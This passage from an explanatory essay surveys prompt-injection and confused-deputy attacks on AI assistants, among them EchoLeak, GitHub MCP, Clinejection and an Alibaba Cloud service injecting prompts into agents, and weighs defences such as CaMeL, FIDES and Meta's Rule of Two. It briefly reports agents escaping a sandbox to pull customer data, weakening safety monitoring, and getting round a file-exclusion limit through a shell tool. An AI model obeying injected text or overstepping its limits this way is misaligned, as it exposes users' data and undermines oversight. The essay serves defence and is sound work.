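The next tool call then looks like any other. It contains a tool's name and inputs, such as a file and an address to send it to, but no record of whose words led to it. The host can check that the assistant is allowed to use the mail plugin, much as Tymshare's operating system checked that the compiler could write to its directory. In both cases the program has the permission, but someone else benefits from its use.

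An AI assistant is harder to fix than Hardy's compiler. The compiler's programmer knew which lines wrote statistics for Tymshare and which wrote debugging information for the customer, so each line could use the right key. The compiler did its job correctly and lacked only a way to specify on whose behalf it was acting. In an assistant, the stranger's text can change what the model is trying to do. If the model mistook a sentence in an email for the user's request, it would use the user's key. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) nevertheless recommends capabilities for AI agents. They could help if ordinary software, rather than the model, decided which keys were available for a task.

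In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program to be free of such attacks. They related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence operations that should be trustworthy. An assistant with one shared conversation starts at a disadvantage by that standard, because any sentence in the conversation can influence any later tool call.

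Tymshare's compiler would have overwritten the bills every time, whereas a model may ignore a hidden instruction one time and follow it the next, which makes attacks less reliable. But Tymshare's customer needed to know the exact name of the billing file. An attacker who writes to an assistant may only need to describe what they want, and the model can find it.

### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three conditions that an attacker needs to steal data through an assistant. The assistant must have access to private data, read content that the attacker could have written, and be able to communicate with the outside world. A user can check these conditions without knowing how a model works. If the assistant has no private data, there is nothing to steal, and if it reads only what its user wrote, the attacker has no way to give it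 instructions. If it cannot send anything out, the attacker may mislead it but will not receive the data.

The conditions concern theft, and an assistant that doesn't meet all of them can still do harm. For example, an instruction hidden in a document could make an assistant delete files, which requires neither access to secrets nor a connection to the attacker. But the test works well for theft, which is the closest parallel to what gadgets exposed.

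Each condition is broader than it may seem. Willison notes that any request to a website can carry stolen data, since the address can contain text. An assistant can therefore leak information by opening a page, loading an image, or offering the user a link to click. A plugin that only looks things up on the web can bring in an attacker's text and take private data out, even though it cannot send messages. Email meets two of the three conditions because a mailbox is private and anyone can write to it, and a mail plugin that can also reply meets all three by itself.

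Willison criticizes the Model Context Protocol for encouraging people to combine tools from different sources. Each company can make its own tool safe as long as certain other tools are absent, but it can't control what else the user connects.

### Counting the paths

The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a user connects five plugins, all honest and perfectly confined to their jobs. Three can only read private data: one reads mail, one documents and one a calendar. The other two can only send. One posts in a chat channel that people at other companies can see, and the other files reports on a public website.

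If the plugins are kept apart, none of them can leak private data, because the three readers cannot send it anywhere and the two senders have none to send. When a model connects them, it can take data from any reader and pass it to either sender, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 paths from private data to an outside party. Data can follow any of these paths without any plugin exceeding its scope. Another reader would add two paths, and another sender would add three.

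Somebody who reviewed the five plugins separately would correctly approve each one but miss the six paths, which exist only when the plugins are used together. If mail is the only source of text from strangers, even an attack on the documents or the calendar would begin with an email, because an instruction in an email can lead the model to read from any plugin. The path count is the number of ways data can leave after a user adds five plugins, each of them a reasonable choice. It does not measure how likely an attack is to succeed, which depends on the model and the attacker.

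Under Windows full trust, each of five gadgets could have read private files and sent them out by itself. The five plugins are safer in one respect, because a malicious calendar plugin that can only read cannot send the calendar to its developer. But the model connecting them has much the same authority as one fully trusted gadget. Many real plugins, especially local servers, are also less confined than the ones in the illustration.

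### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed this kind of leak in a product that many companies use. To answer a user's question, Copilot searches their work email and documents and adds relevant material to the text the model reads. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could make Copilot send out internal data by sending an employee one specially written email, without the employee clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could expose any data in Copilot's context, meaning any text the model had been given.

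The boundary between an outsider's email and the company's own information failed even though Microsoft had defended it. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, explains that the attack combined several bypasses, including one for a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect this kind of injection and another for a filter that removed links. Each protection covered part of the route, and the attacker had to get past all of them. This suggests that layers of protection make an attack more laborious, though they did not prevent this one.

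Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the researchers published their findings on June 11. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had accessed user data. That statement is somewhat more credible than Google's assurance about the Watchfire flaw in 2007, because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and can see more of what happens there.

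EchoLeak did not require a third-party plugin. Microsoft made the assistant and ran the mail and document services it searched, and only the email came from outside. A company that bars third-party plugins may still let text from outsiders into the conversation.

### One server with all three conditions

In another 2025 case, a single plugin met all of Willison's conditions. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, offers an official MCP server that lets an assistant work with a user's projects. The server could read a project's public issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone can file. It could also read the user's private projects and propose changes to public ones, where other people could see them.

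Researchers showed that text in a public issue could cause an assistant to copy information from a private project into a proposal in a public one. Both projects were in the same account, and the user had authorised the server to work with both. The server did not malfunction. Like many of the cases Willison has collected, this was a demonstration and not a known theft.

If the user had given the server access to only the public project, the attacker could still have misled the assistant but would have found nothing private to take. This restriction would be less convenient for programmers who work on private and public projects in the same session, but most people who want help with public bug reports do not need the assistant to read their unpublished code.

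Such cases have continued to appear in coding assistants. *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (The Hacker News, August 2026) reported a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant. Text planted in a project folder could lead Kiro to send out sensitive data through its add-ons, called Powers, once the user had opened the folder and written to the assistant. A programmer who downloads someone else's project might reasonably think it is safe to ask an assistant about the code before running it.

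### Gaps in the way out

Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already known from a dozen products. Most vendors fixed their products promptly, usually by closing the route through which data had left. The model generally remained as easy to mislead as before.

This approach depends on knowing every way data can leave the system, and companies have repeatedly missed one. The cases in the table come from Willison's running record.

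| Product | Control on outgoing data | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Images could load only from approved domains | One approved domain had expired, so researchers registered it themselves |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Its browser could open only approved domains | The list included a public service that records the requests it receives |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Traffic could go only to approved domains | The list included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could have an account |
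| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Emails that needed no approval went to the user's own inbox | Those emails could load images from outside websites |
| Claude's web tool, July 2026 | It could open only addresses supplied by the user or a search | It could also follow links on pages it had already opened |

These are ordinary software mistakes, and a company can fix each of them without making the model better at recognising attacks. Salesforce corrected its list and added a check on the links its agent produced. The researcher Ayush Paul used the exception for links on pages that Claude had already opened to obtain a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory of past conversations. Anthropic later removed the exception, but paid no reward for the report because, it said, it had already found the problem.

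Google at first responded to a report about Antigravity, its programming tool, much as it had responded to Robert Hansen in 2008. The researcher, who had reported that Antigravity could leak data through images, wrote that Google had classed this as intended behaviour. Google later publicly listed data leaks through prompt injection as a known issue in the product and said it was working on fixes.

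The vendors' record is somewhat encouraging, because they could often stop a particular attack by closing one gap. But these gaps existed even though the vendors had considered the danger and tried to limit outgoing data. Users who assemble their own set of plugins may have no such limit, and nobody is responsible for finding the gaps in their combination.

How often an attack succeeds also depends on the model. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 attempts worked against its latest models in Claude Code's automatic mode. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He could also think of an attack that this kind of protection might not stop.

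### A confused deputy that understood correctly

An assistant can also be a confused deputy when the model makes no mistake. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that the assistant started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but did not check that a person had made the click. Another extension could therefore fake the click.

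Even if the other extension had no permission to read the user's mail, it could use Claude's, as Tymshare's customer had used the compiler's. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, and critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking for approval.

The error was in the software that accepted the click. Claude correctly carried out a task that its own software had passed to it, and the attack didn't need a hidden instruction to deceive the model. Unlike prompt injection, this flaw has a conventional remedy, since a browser can distinguish a real click from an imitation. Other products have had related problems. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (The Hacker News, September 2026) described a demonstration in which a single extension took over the AI features of five products, including Chrome and Edge, and in some cases reached files.

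Some of these failures could have happened just as easily with a host that ran fixed code, so the model's difficulty with instructions does not explain every leak in an AI assistant. The presence of a model made those failures more serious mainly because the assistant already had access to so much.

### Cline and the unauthorised release

The strongest public evidence from 2026 that someone has used prompt injection to do real damage comes from Cline, an AI coding tool. The project used a Claude-based bot to sort issues filed on GitHub. On February 9, the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an attacker could use text in an issue to take over Cline's releases. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), someone exploited the flaw eight days later and published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

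The attack crossed the boundary between a public form and the credentials for publishing software. The bot was meant to read and sort issues and had no need to affect releases. But the project's automation connected the bot's work to the release process, and it had a separate weakness in how it reused stored files. The attacker exploited both the connection and the weakness. Snyk observes that none of the techniques was new, which makes the attack resemble the 2004 composition attack on Google Desktop, where each part seemed safe on its own.

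For eight hours, anyone who installed or updated the program also got OpenClaw, the open-source AI agent, without asking for it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, though fewer computers may have been affected.

Cline withdrew the release and revoked the publishing token the same day. According to the AI Incident Database, the company described OpenClaw as non-malicious and said it had found no evidence that the incident exposed user data. Khan denied testing the attack on Cline's own project and said the tests used a copy.

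The attacker gained control of a real product and used it to install software on other people's computers, but nobody has shown that private data left those computers. That outcome depended a lot on what the attacker chose to install, since someone who could add OpenClaw to the release could have added a password stealer. Cline's users could not have protected themselves by being careful about what their own assistants read, because the attacker misled Cline's bot.

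Little public evidence shows how often criminals attempt such attacks. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks, so the number of confirmed cases may be small because the method is new.

### A service that asked the agent for more

In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of computing services, admitted to returning instructions to its customers' AI agents. A developer had been using an agent with the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, ordinary queries began to return errors containing a long English passage addressed to the agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the passage included requests for information the queries didn't need, such as the computer's login name,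 the developer's email address, the agent's task and the instructions it was working under.

Alibaba Cloud said the message was a security measure against suspected automated abuse. It promised to use such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop delivering them as prompts. Its explanation may be incomplete, because it blamed a high rate of requests but the developer later got the same message from a single request. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

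The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. But the incident is a clear example of a service trying to use an agent's authority in place of its own. Alibaba Cloud had no direct access to the files and settings on the developer's computer, so its software requested the information from the agent, which did. Restricting the company's own access to the computer would have made no difference, because the request didn't depend on it.

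This case also shows that the advice to use only trusted plugins has limits. The developer was using a major company's official tool, and checks on the connection indicated that the message came from the company's own service. A user who had approved the tool might have had good reason to trust its answers about cloud computing, but had not agreed to let those answers direct the agent.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

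In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars through prompt injection. Thirteen months later, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of the company's AI tools. The public record does not establish that this was the prompt injection disaster Willison had been expecting.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report. In September 2026, a Binance engineer looking for a new job downloaded malware in a coding test from a fake employer. On October 20, the attackers used the engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to empty internet-connected wallets.

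*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) puts more emphasis on "vibe coding", in which people have AI write their software. This refers to an earlier part of the attack, in June, when the attackers used an AI coding tool only as bait. An employee who wanted to install it clicked on a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of an ordinary developer tool. Binance replaced that computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

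The published accounts do not establish how the attackers used the internal tool on October 20. They may have operated it from the engineer's computer, with permissions the engineer already had. In that case the tool saved them some effort, and the theft began with a stolen account. If the tool could reach systems that the engineer could not, it acted as a confused deputy, and Binance had given it too much authority. The attackers may also have planted instructions for the tool to read, though none of the accounts mentions a hidden instruction.

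Ori Segal, a security executive with no inside knowledge of the investigation, called Binance's own AI the only new element in the attack on the company. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says that the other elements, including a false recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, did not require a model. The overly broad permission is a long-familiar failure of least privilege. Until Binance explains how the attackers used the tool, the theft is good evidence that a company's AI tools are worth hijacking, but not that prompt injection has caused a multibillion-dollar loss.

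### When nobody is attacking

An assistant can expose data even if every email it reads is honest. Suppose a supplier writes to ask whether a company would accept a higher price, and an employee tells an assistant to deal with it. The model searches the employee's files, finds a memo stating the most the company is willing to pay, and mentions the figure in a polite reply. The file and email plugins both work properly. The assistant has permission to read the memo and send the email, but the employee never meant it to do one after the other.

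This accident requires only two of Willison's conditions, private data and a way to send it. The supplier's email was not an attack, so a perfect defence against hidden instructions would not have prevented the accident. Even with that defence, a model that misjudged what its user wanted could use any of the six paths in the earlier illustration.

Access scopes cannot easily prevent this, because they specify data and actions, while what the user intends changes from one occasion to the next. The employee might want the assistant to quote the same memo to a colleague an hour later. Requiring approval before each email would help if the employee read the reply carefully, but people approve most of what an assistant shows them.

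The recorded incidents from 2026 mostly involve agents under test, and some were much more serious than a careless email. On October 30, WorkOS, which sells sign-in software and other tools to developers, discovered that someone had retrieved customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), the company later explained that a researcher had been evaluating an AI agent designed to test computer security, and the agent had left its isolated environment and got into the sales tool. WorkOS said the researcher had not intended this, and it identified four security gaps that had let the agent in.

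This account depends partly on what the researcher told WorkOS. The agent was also meant to find ways into computer systems, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how an office assistant would act. But in October, India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, also warned that AI agents had accessed confidential data at Indian organisations during testing, according to The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026).

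In 2026, OpenAI also published accounts of a series of incidents in which its own agents had misbehaved. ABC News reported in October that in two of them, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

The Antigravity demonstration is a smaller and clearer example of a model getting past a limit. By default, Antigravity refused to open files that a project had marked for exclusion, a common way of keeping passwords out of shared code. When the model could not open such a file with its usual tools, it tried a more general tool that ran commands on the computer. An attacker had supplied the goal, but the model found this route itself, and it could presumably do the same while carrying out a user's request. A limit on one tool is therefore weak if another tool can reach the same data, even when nobody has planned to combine them.

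### What gadgets had in common with this

The flaw in the Feed Headlines gadget closely resembled prompt injection, but Microsoft could fix it because HTML has rules that distinguish text from script. Google Desktop's results page also mixed private and public text, but an attacker needed code to read it and could not simply ask Google Desktop for its contents.

Gadgets could also be confused deputies for one another. The website that revealed the Contacts gadget's secret number was one, and adding the sender's identity to the message fixed this. An assistant's host can record which plugin supplied a piece of text, but this does not ensure that the model will treat the text according to its source.

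It is much harder to find a gadget that exceeded its user's wishes in the way an agent can. The nearest case is probably the early version of Google Desktop, which indexed the files of everyone who shared a computer, whether or not they had agreed. Nobody had attacked the program, and it had the permissions it needed. But it did the same thing on every shared computer, so researchers could discover the behaviour by testing and Google could remove it by changing the code. An agent, however, may stay within a limit throughout testing and then get around it when a user gives it a slightly different task.

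## Whether plugins can be isolated when a model connects them

To limit leaks between plugins, engineers who favour least privilege can avoid giving one model all the plugins' data and permissions. Several research groups have divided up the model's work so that outside text either stays inside one plugin or never reaches the part of the system that chooses what to do. In tests, these designs stopped most and sometimes all attacks. However, they made assistants slower or less capable, and they have no good way to handle requests where the choice of the next step depends on outside text.

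### A separate model for each plugin

The design in *IsolateGPT* resembles the way a browser separates websites. Each plugin runs in its own process, with its own copy of a language model and its own memory. A central program, the hub, takes the user's requests and passes messages between plugins. Suppose a user asks the assistant to email a report from an online drive:

1. A model in the hub reads the request and the descriptions of the available plugins. It plans to use the email plugin, with help from the drive plugin.
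2. The hub starts the email plugin and gives it the request, along with any stored details it needs, if the user agrees.
3. The email plugin's model works out that it needs a file and asks the hub for help. It does not learn which drive plugin the user has.
4. The hub replies with the format that the request and the answer must follow. Ordinary code checks each message and discards any that do not fit.
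5. If the user approves, the hub passes the request to the drive plugin and later returns the file.

A fixed format works well for a date or a number, but a sentence can fit the format and still contain a hidden instruction. The researchers knew of no foolproof way to detect one, so the user has to check messages that contain free text. The hub helps by comparing each exchange with the plan it made before any plugin ran and warning the user if the exchange was not in the plan.

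The researchers compared this design with a similar assistant whose plugins shared one conversation, using GPT-4 for both. They ran 1,598 attacks in which plugins tried to control one another or steal data. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded, and the model itself blocked many of the others. With isolation, an attack could succeed only if the user gave permission, and 7.6% of the attacks led to a permission request. The hub attached a warning to each request.

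This is a good result, but nobody measured how users would answer, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. A warning that appears only when something unexpected happens should work better, as long as it rarely appears during ordinary use.

Isolation also prevented a leak that involved no attacker. In one demonstration, a user told a medical plugin about recent heart surgery and later asked a travel plugin to book a flight. The travel plugin's description called for personal information in loose terms, so the assistant that both plugins shared gave it the medical details. IsolateGPT prompted the user for permission before sharing them. The user refused, and then had to enter the details for the flight by hand.

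The isolated assistant answered as many test requests correctly as the shared one, including 95% of those in which plugins had to work together. About three-quarters of the requests took less than 30% longer with isolation. That figure somewhat understates the delay when plugins are used, because 42 of the 103 requests used none. When plugins had to exchange data, the average time rose from 25 seconds to 49. The software approved every permission request automatically, so these times exclude the seconds a person would spend reading the requests. In a sample of the requests, the isolated assistant cost 1.85 times as much to run as the shared one.

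IsolateGPT is not designed to stop an attack that stays within a single plugin. This is a serious gap for a plugin that can both read and send mail, because a malicious message could mislead the plugin's model and put the rest of the mailbox at risk. Isolation would keep the attack from spreading to the user's drive, but the mailbox's safety would depend on how the user answered when the assistant asked for permission to send.

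### A plan that outside text cannot change

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text, rather than giving each plugin its own model. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL builds on an idea he proposed two years earlier. The planning model receives only the user's request, never what the tools return, and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads emails, documents and web pages but cannot call any tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

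DeepMind's example is a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are both in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have altered. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. The planning model writes the steps: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, and send it to the address.
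2. The interpreter fetches the notes and tags them with their source.
3. The second model reads the notes and returns an address and a name. The interpreter tags both as coming from the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the document, which has its own tag listing who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the user's rules. If they treat the address as trusted, it sends the document. If not, it can ask the user.

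If the attacker has added an instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox, it may mislead the second model, but no mail is forwarded because that model has no tools and the plan contains no step for forwarding mail.

A cleverer attacker might leave the plan unchanged and replace Bob's address with another one. Willison's original design would have followed the plan and sent the document to the wrong address. DeepMind pointed out this flaw and added the tags to fix it. The tags show that the address came from the notes, so the interpreter needs the user's approval to send the document unless the user's rules already allow that address. Hardy's compiler had no record of whose information it was using.

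Some attacks could still work. If the attacker changed the document's name, Bob might receive the wrong file, unless the rules also checked whether he was allowed to read it. An attacker whose own address was already on the trusted list could receive Bob's document. The user might also approve a false address. If Bob is a new contact, his real address would prompt the same question as the attacker's, and the user may have asked the assistant to look up the address because they did not know it.

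DeepMind acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the rules, and that too many questions may lead people to approve everything. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and is still nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about security policies. He hopes for a version with well-chosen defaults.

CaMeL can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the second model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company running the larger planning model would then receive the user's request but not the emails or documents.

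CaMeL checks its rules when the plan reaches each tool call, so it can find a violation late in the task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network. An assistant might spend a long time investigating a security alert before the check shows that its plan has no step for getting approval. The paper's extension to CaMeL examines every path through the plan before it runs. If a path breaks a rule, the extension describes the problem to the planning model, which can then repair the plan. Because the extension simplifies loops, it may also reject some safe plans.

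### Labels for secrecy and trust

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses similar tags but lets the assistant plan as it goes. It gives each piece of data two tags, one listing who may read it and the other marking whether its source is trusted.

When the assistant combines data, the result gets the stricter label. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. A summary of both may go only to people on both lists:

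{Ann, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

In the same way, a summary of ten trusted emails and one untrusted email counts as untrusted.

FIDES uses these labels to enforce two main rules. The assistant may take an action with real consequences only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. It may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second rule limits the damage even if an attacker has fooled the model, and it can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. For example, if a supplier asks about a higher price, the software would block a reply that used a memo stating the most the company will pay, because the supplier would not be allowed to read that memo.

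This gives the host something to check besides whether the assistant has permission to use its email plugin. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns companies that a valid credential alone does not show which actions are authorised, and tells them to verify whom an agent is acting for.

If the first rule were applied simply, reading one email from a stranger would make everything in the conversation untrusted, and the assistant would become almost useless. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results where the planning model cannot see them. The model can still pass a stored result to another tool without reading it.

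Sometimes the planning model needs to know something about text it doesn't read. Suppose the user wants the assistant to read three emails and, if any of them asks for a meeting, add it to the calendar. A separate model without tools can read the emails and answer only yes or no. A malicious email might cause the wrong answer, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction to forward the mailbox. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the date and names, and the planning model sends them to the calendar without reading them.

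An attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar or make a summary misleading. The labels also do not cover everything an observer could infer from which tools the assistant uses. For instance, if the assistant contacts a lawyer only when a private file mentions a lawsuit, anyone who sees the contact can infer that the file mentions one. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would rule out too many useful actions.

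### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers have tested CaMeL and FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an assistant simulated office, travel, banking and chat accounts. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). The security tests hide an attacker's instructions in data that the assistant reads while doing one of the tasks. AgentDojo measures how often the attacker succeeds and how often the user gets what they asked for.

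Costa and colleagues ran FIDES and an ordinary assistant, each with and without their security rules. All four versions in the table used GPT-4o. The last column is a simple average of the scores for the four kinds of account.

| Version | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary assistant with the rules | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without the rules | 21 | 61% |
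| FIDES with the rules | 0 | 50% |

Costa and colleagues write that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic assistant that follows the same rules. Hiding untrusted text reduced the number of tasks lost to the rules, but FIDES's completion rate was still 34 percentage points below that of the unprotected assistant, a drop of about two-fifths.

No attack succeeded, but the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would come from. A company would have to work out which fields a stranger could write to, and one mistake could let an attack through. Still, the rules do not depend on recognising an attack, so they should work as well against one with unfamiliar wording.

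*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completes 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, but gives no figure for an unprotected assistant. It also estimates that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls and that, assuming GPT-4's speed, checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds. Newer models may take less time.

The best comparison is *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten defences with five models. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but on four of the models it caused the largest drop in completed tasks. Two other designs, Progent and ROPE, caused much smaller drops. Progent restricts an assistant to the tool calls that the user's request seems to need. ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can trace the value back to the user. Neither reduced task completion by more than 7 percentage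 points in the main AgentDojo tests, but attacks against them still succeeded in up to 11% of cases, depending on the kind of task.

These results suggest that an assistant can have considerable protection while losing far fewer tasks than FIDES did. However, Ma and three other *AutoDojo* researchers also helped develop ROPE, so a test by a separate group would be useful. Developers can already try FIDES through a Microsoft tutorial with code, and IsolateGPT through an add-on its researchers released with LlamaIndex, which makes tools for building AI applications.

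Isolation is harder for an assistant that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. CaMeL's planning model cannot see the screen, so it has to write instructions in advance for everything that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that such plans needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with five and four for AgentDojo tasks. The paper's assistant kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The detailed plans improved the performance of some smaller models by as much as 19%.

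An attacker could not add a new step to these plans, but could show the assistant something false and lead it to follow the wrong branch. For example, the assistant might mistake an advertisement for a cookie notice and click on it. Security rules help less here because a click might close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. A plugin's "send email" function is easier to control because the call has a defined effect and the host can check the recipient. Plugins may therefore be safer than letting an assistant use the same services through the screen.

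### Two abilities out of three

CaMeL and FIDES need new software and detailed rules. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler approach that developers can apply to an existing assistant. In one session, an assistant should have no more than two of these abilities:

- reading text from sources that may be untrustworthy
- using private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

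If a task needs all three, the assistant should not act unless a person approves its actions or the developer has another reliable way to check them. The rule is close to Willison's three conditions, but its last item also covers changes such as deleting files or making a payment. Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure, until models can reliably recognise and refuse prompt injection.

An email assistant would normally have all three abilities. Meta describes several ways to remove one. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, which would block most attackers but also genuine emails from new customers. It could work in a test account with no private data, which would be safe but of little use for handling real mail. Or it could read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients, with a person checking drafts to anyone else. The last option is probably the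 most practical, because people receive mail from strangers more often than they need an assistant to write to strangers unsupervised.

Meta suggests different limits for other jobs. A research assistant could browse freely if its browser is not signed in to any of the user's accounts. A travel assistant could search the web and know the traveller's personal details if a person confirms each booking. It should also open only web addresses from trusted sources, because an address it constructed itself could contain private data. A programming assistant with access to a company's internal systems could work without constant approval if it reads only material from authors the company trusts.

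An assistant's abilities can change partway through a task. For example, it might research a question online, then lose its outside connection before opening a company's files. Any hidden instruction it had picked up online could still affect its work, but it could not send the files to anyone. The connection must stay off for the rest of the conversation, because the instruction would still be there.

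For a user with many plugins, the rule would forbid some ordinary combinations, such as mail, private documents and a chat channel that outsiders can read. The host would have to turn off a plugin, limit what it can do, or ask for approval. Meta suggests that tools could include a list of the abilities they involve, so the host could decide whether to allow an action, block it or ask for approval.

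The rule is easy to understand, but it relies heavily on human approval in the cases where people most want automation. Meta accepts that users may confirm a warning without thinking, and that the rule does not suit unattended background tasks. It also says the rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes or replace least privilege.

### Training and filters

AI companies also try to make models better at ignoring hidden instructions, and many add filters that scan outside text before the model reads it. Users don't have to write rules for these methods, and the assistant can, in principle, still do everything it did before. But in the AutoDojo tests, two filters reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half because they removed harmless text that the assistant needed.

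Models have improved, but the success rate of attacks still varies with the setting. VentureBeat reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

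An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, was also vulnerable to repeated attacks. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower measured rate suggests that some attacks kept failing however often the attacker tried, while others worked fairly quickly. Even so, 63% is far too high for an assistant that can send private files without supervision.

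More recent results are encouraging, though less detailed. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Every attack failed in the July test of Claude Code. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but did worse when it came through tools and outside content, as attacks through plugins do.

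Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks often do much worse once attackers can adapt to them, as Ma and colleagues found for several filters. Training a model to resist attacks is still worthwhile because it can make attacks fail even when other protections have gaps. But developers cannot predict from good test results how the model will respond to a new attack. A rule that stops private data from going to unauthorised recipients works however the attack is worded, provided the rule is written correctly.

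### Requests that leave the choice to outside text

The main objection to isolation is that people use an assistant because it can combine information and respond to what it finds. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes separate contexts as effective, but notes that they add complexity and limit how well an agent can combine information from several sources. FIDES left half of the benchmark's tasks unfinished, which supports this objection.

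The hardest cases are requests such as "do everything on the to-do list at this web address". The user has named no actions, so the assistant has to take them from the page. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on an unprotected GPT-4o-mini assistant succeeded 87.5% of the time in such cases, compared with between 43% and 64% when the user had given more specific instructions. Progent often allows the assistant only to read when it gets a request like this. That blocks a payment that an attacker has added to the list, but it also blocks a payment the user wanted.

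A better design cannot entirely remove this conflict. The assistant can do what the list says only if outside text is allowed to choose its actions, and then an attacker who can change the text can choose them too. The host could let only trusted people edit the list, but then its safety would depend on how well the website protected the page.

Some designers reply that an assistant does not need to do everything. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by eleven researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. Their designs deliberately stop agents from "solving arbitrary tasks", which they consider a valuable trade-off. A company that wants help sorting customer emails may not mind that the assistant cannot also reorganise its accounts.

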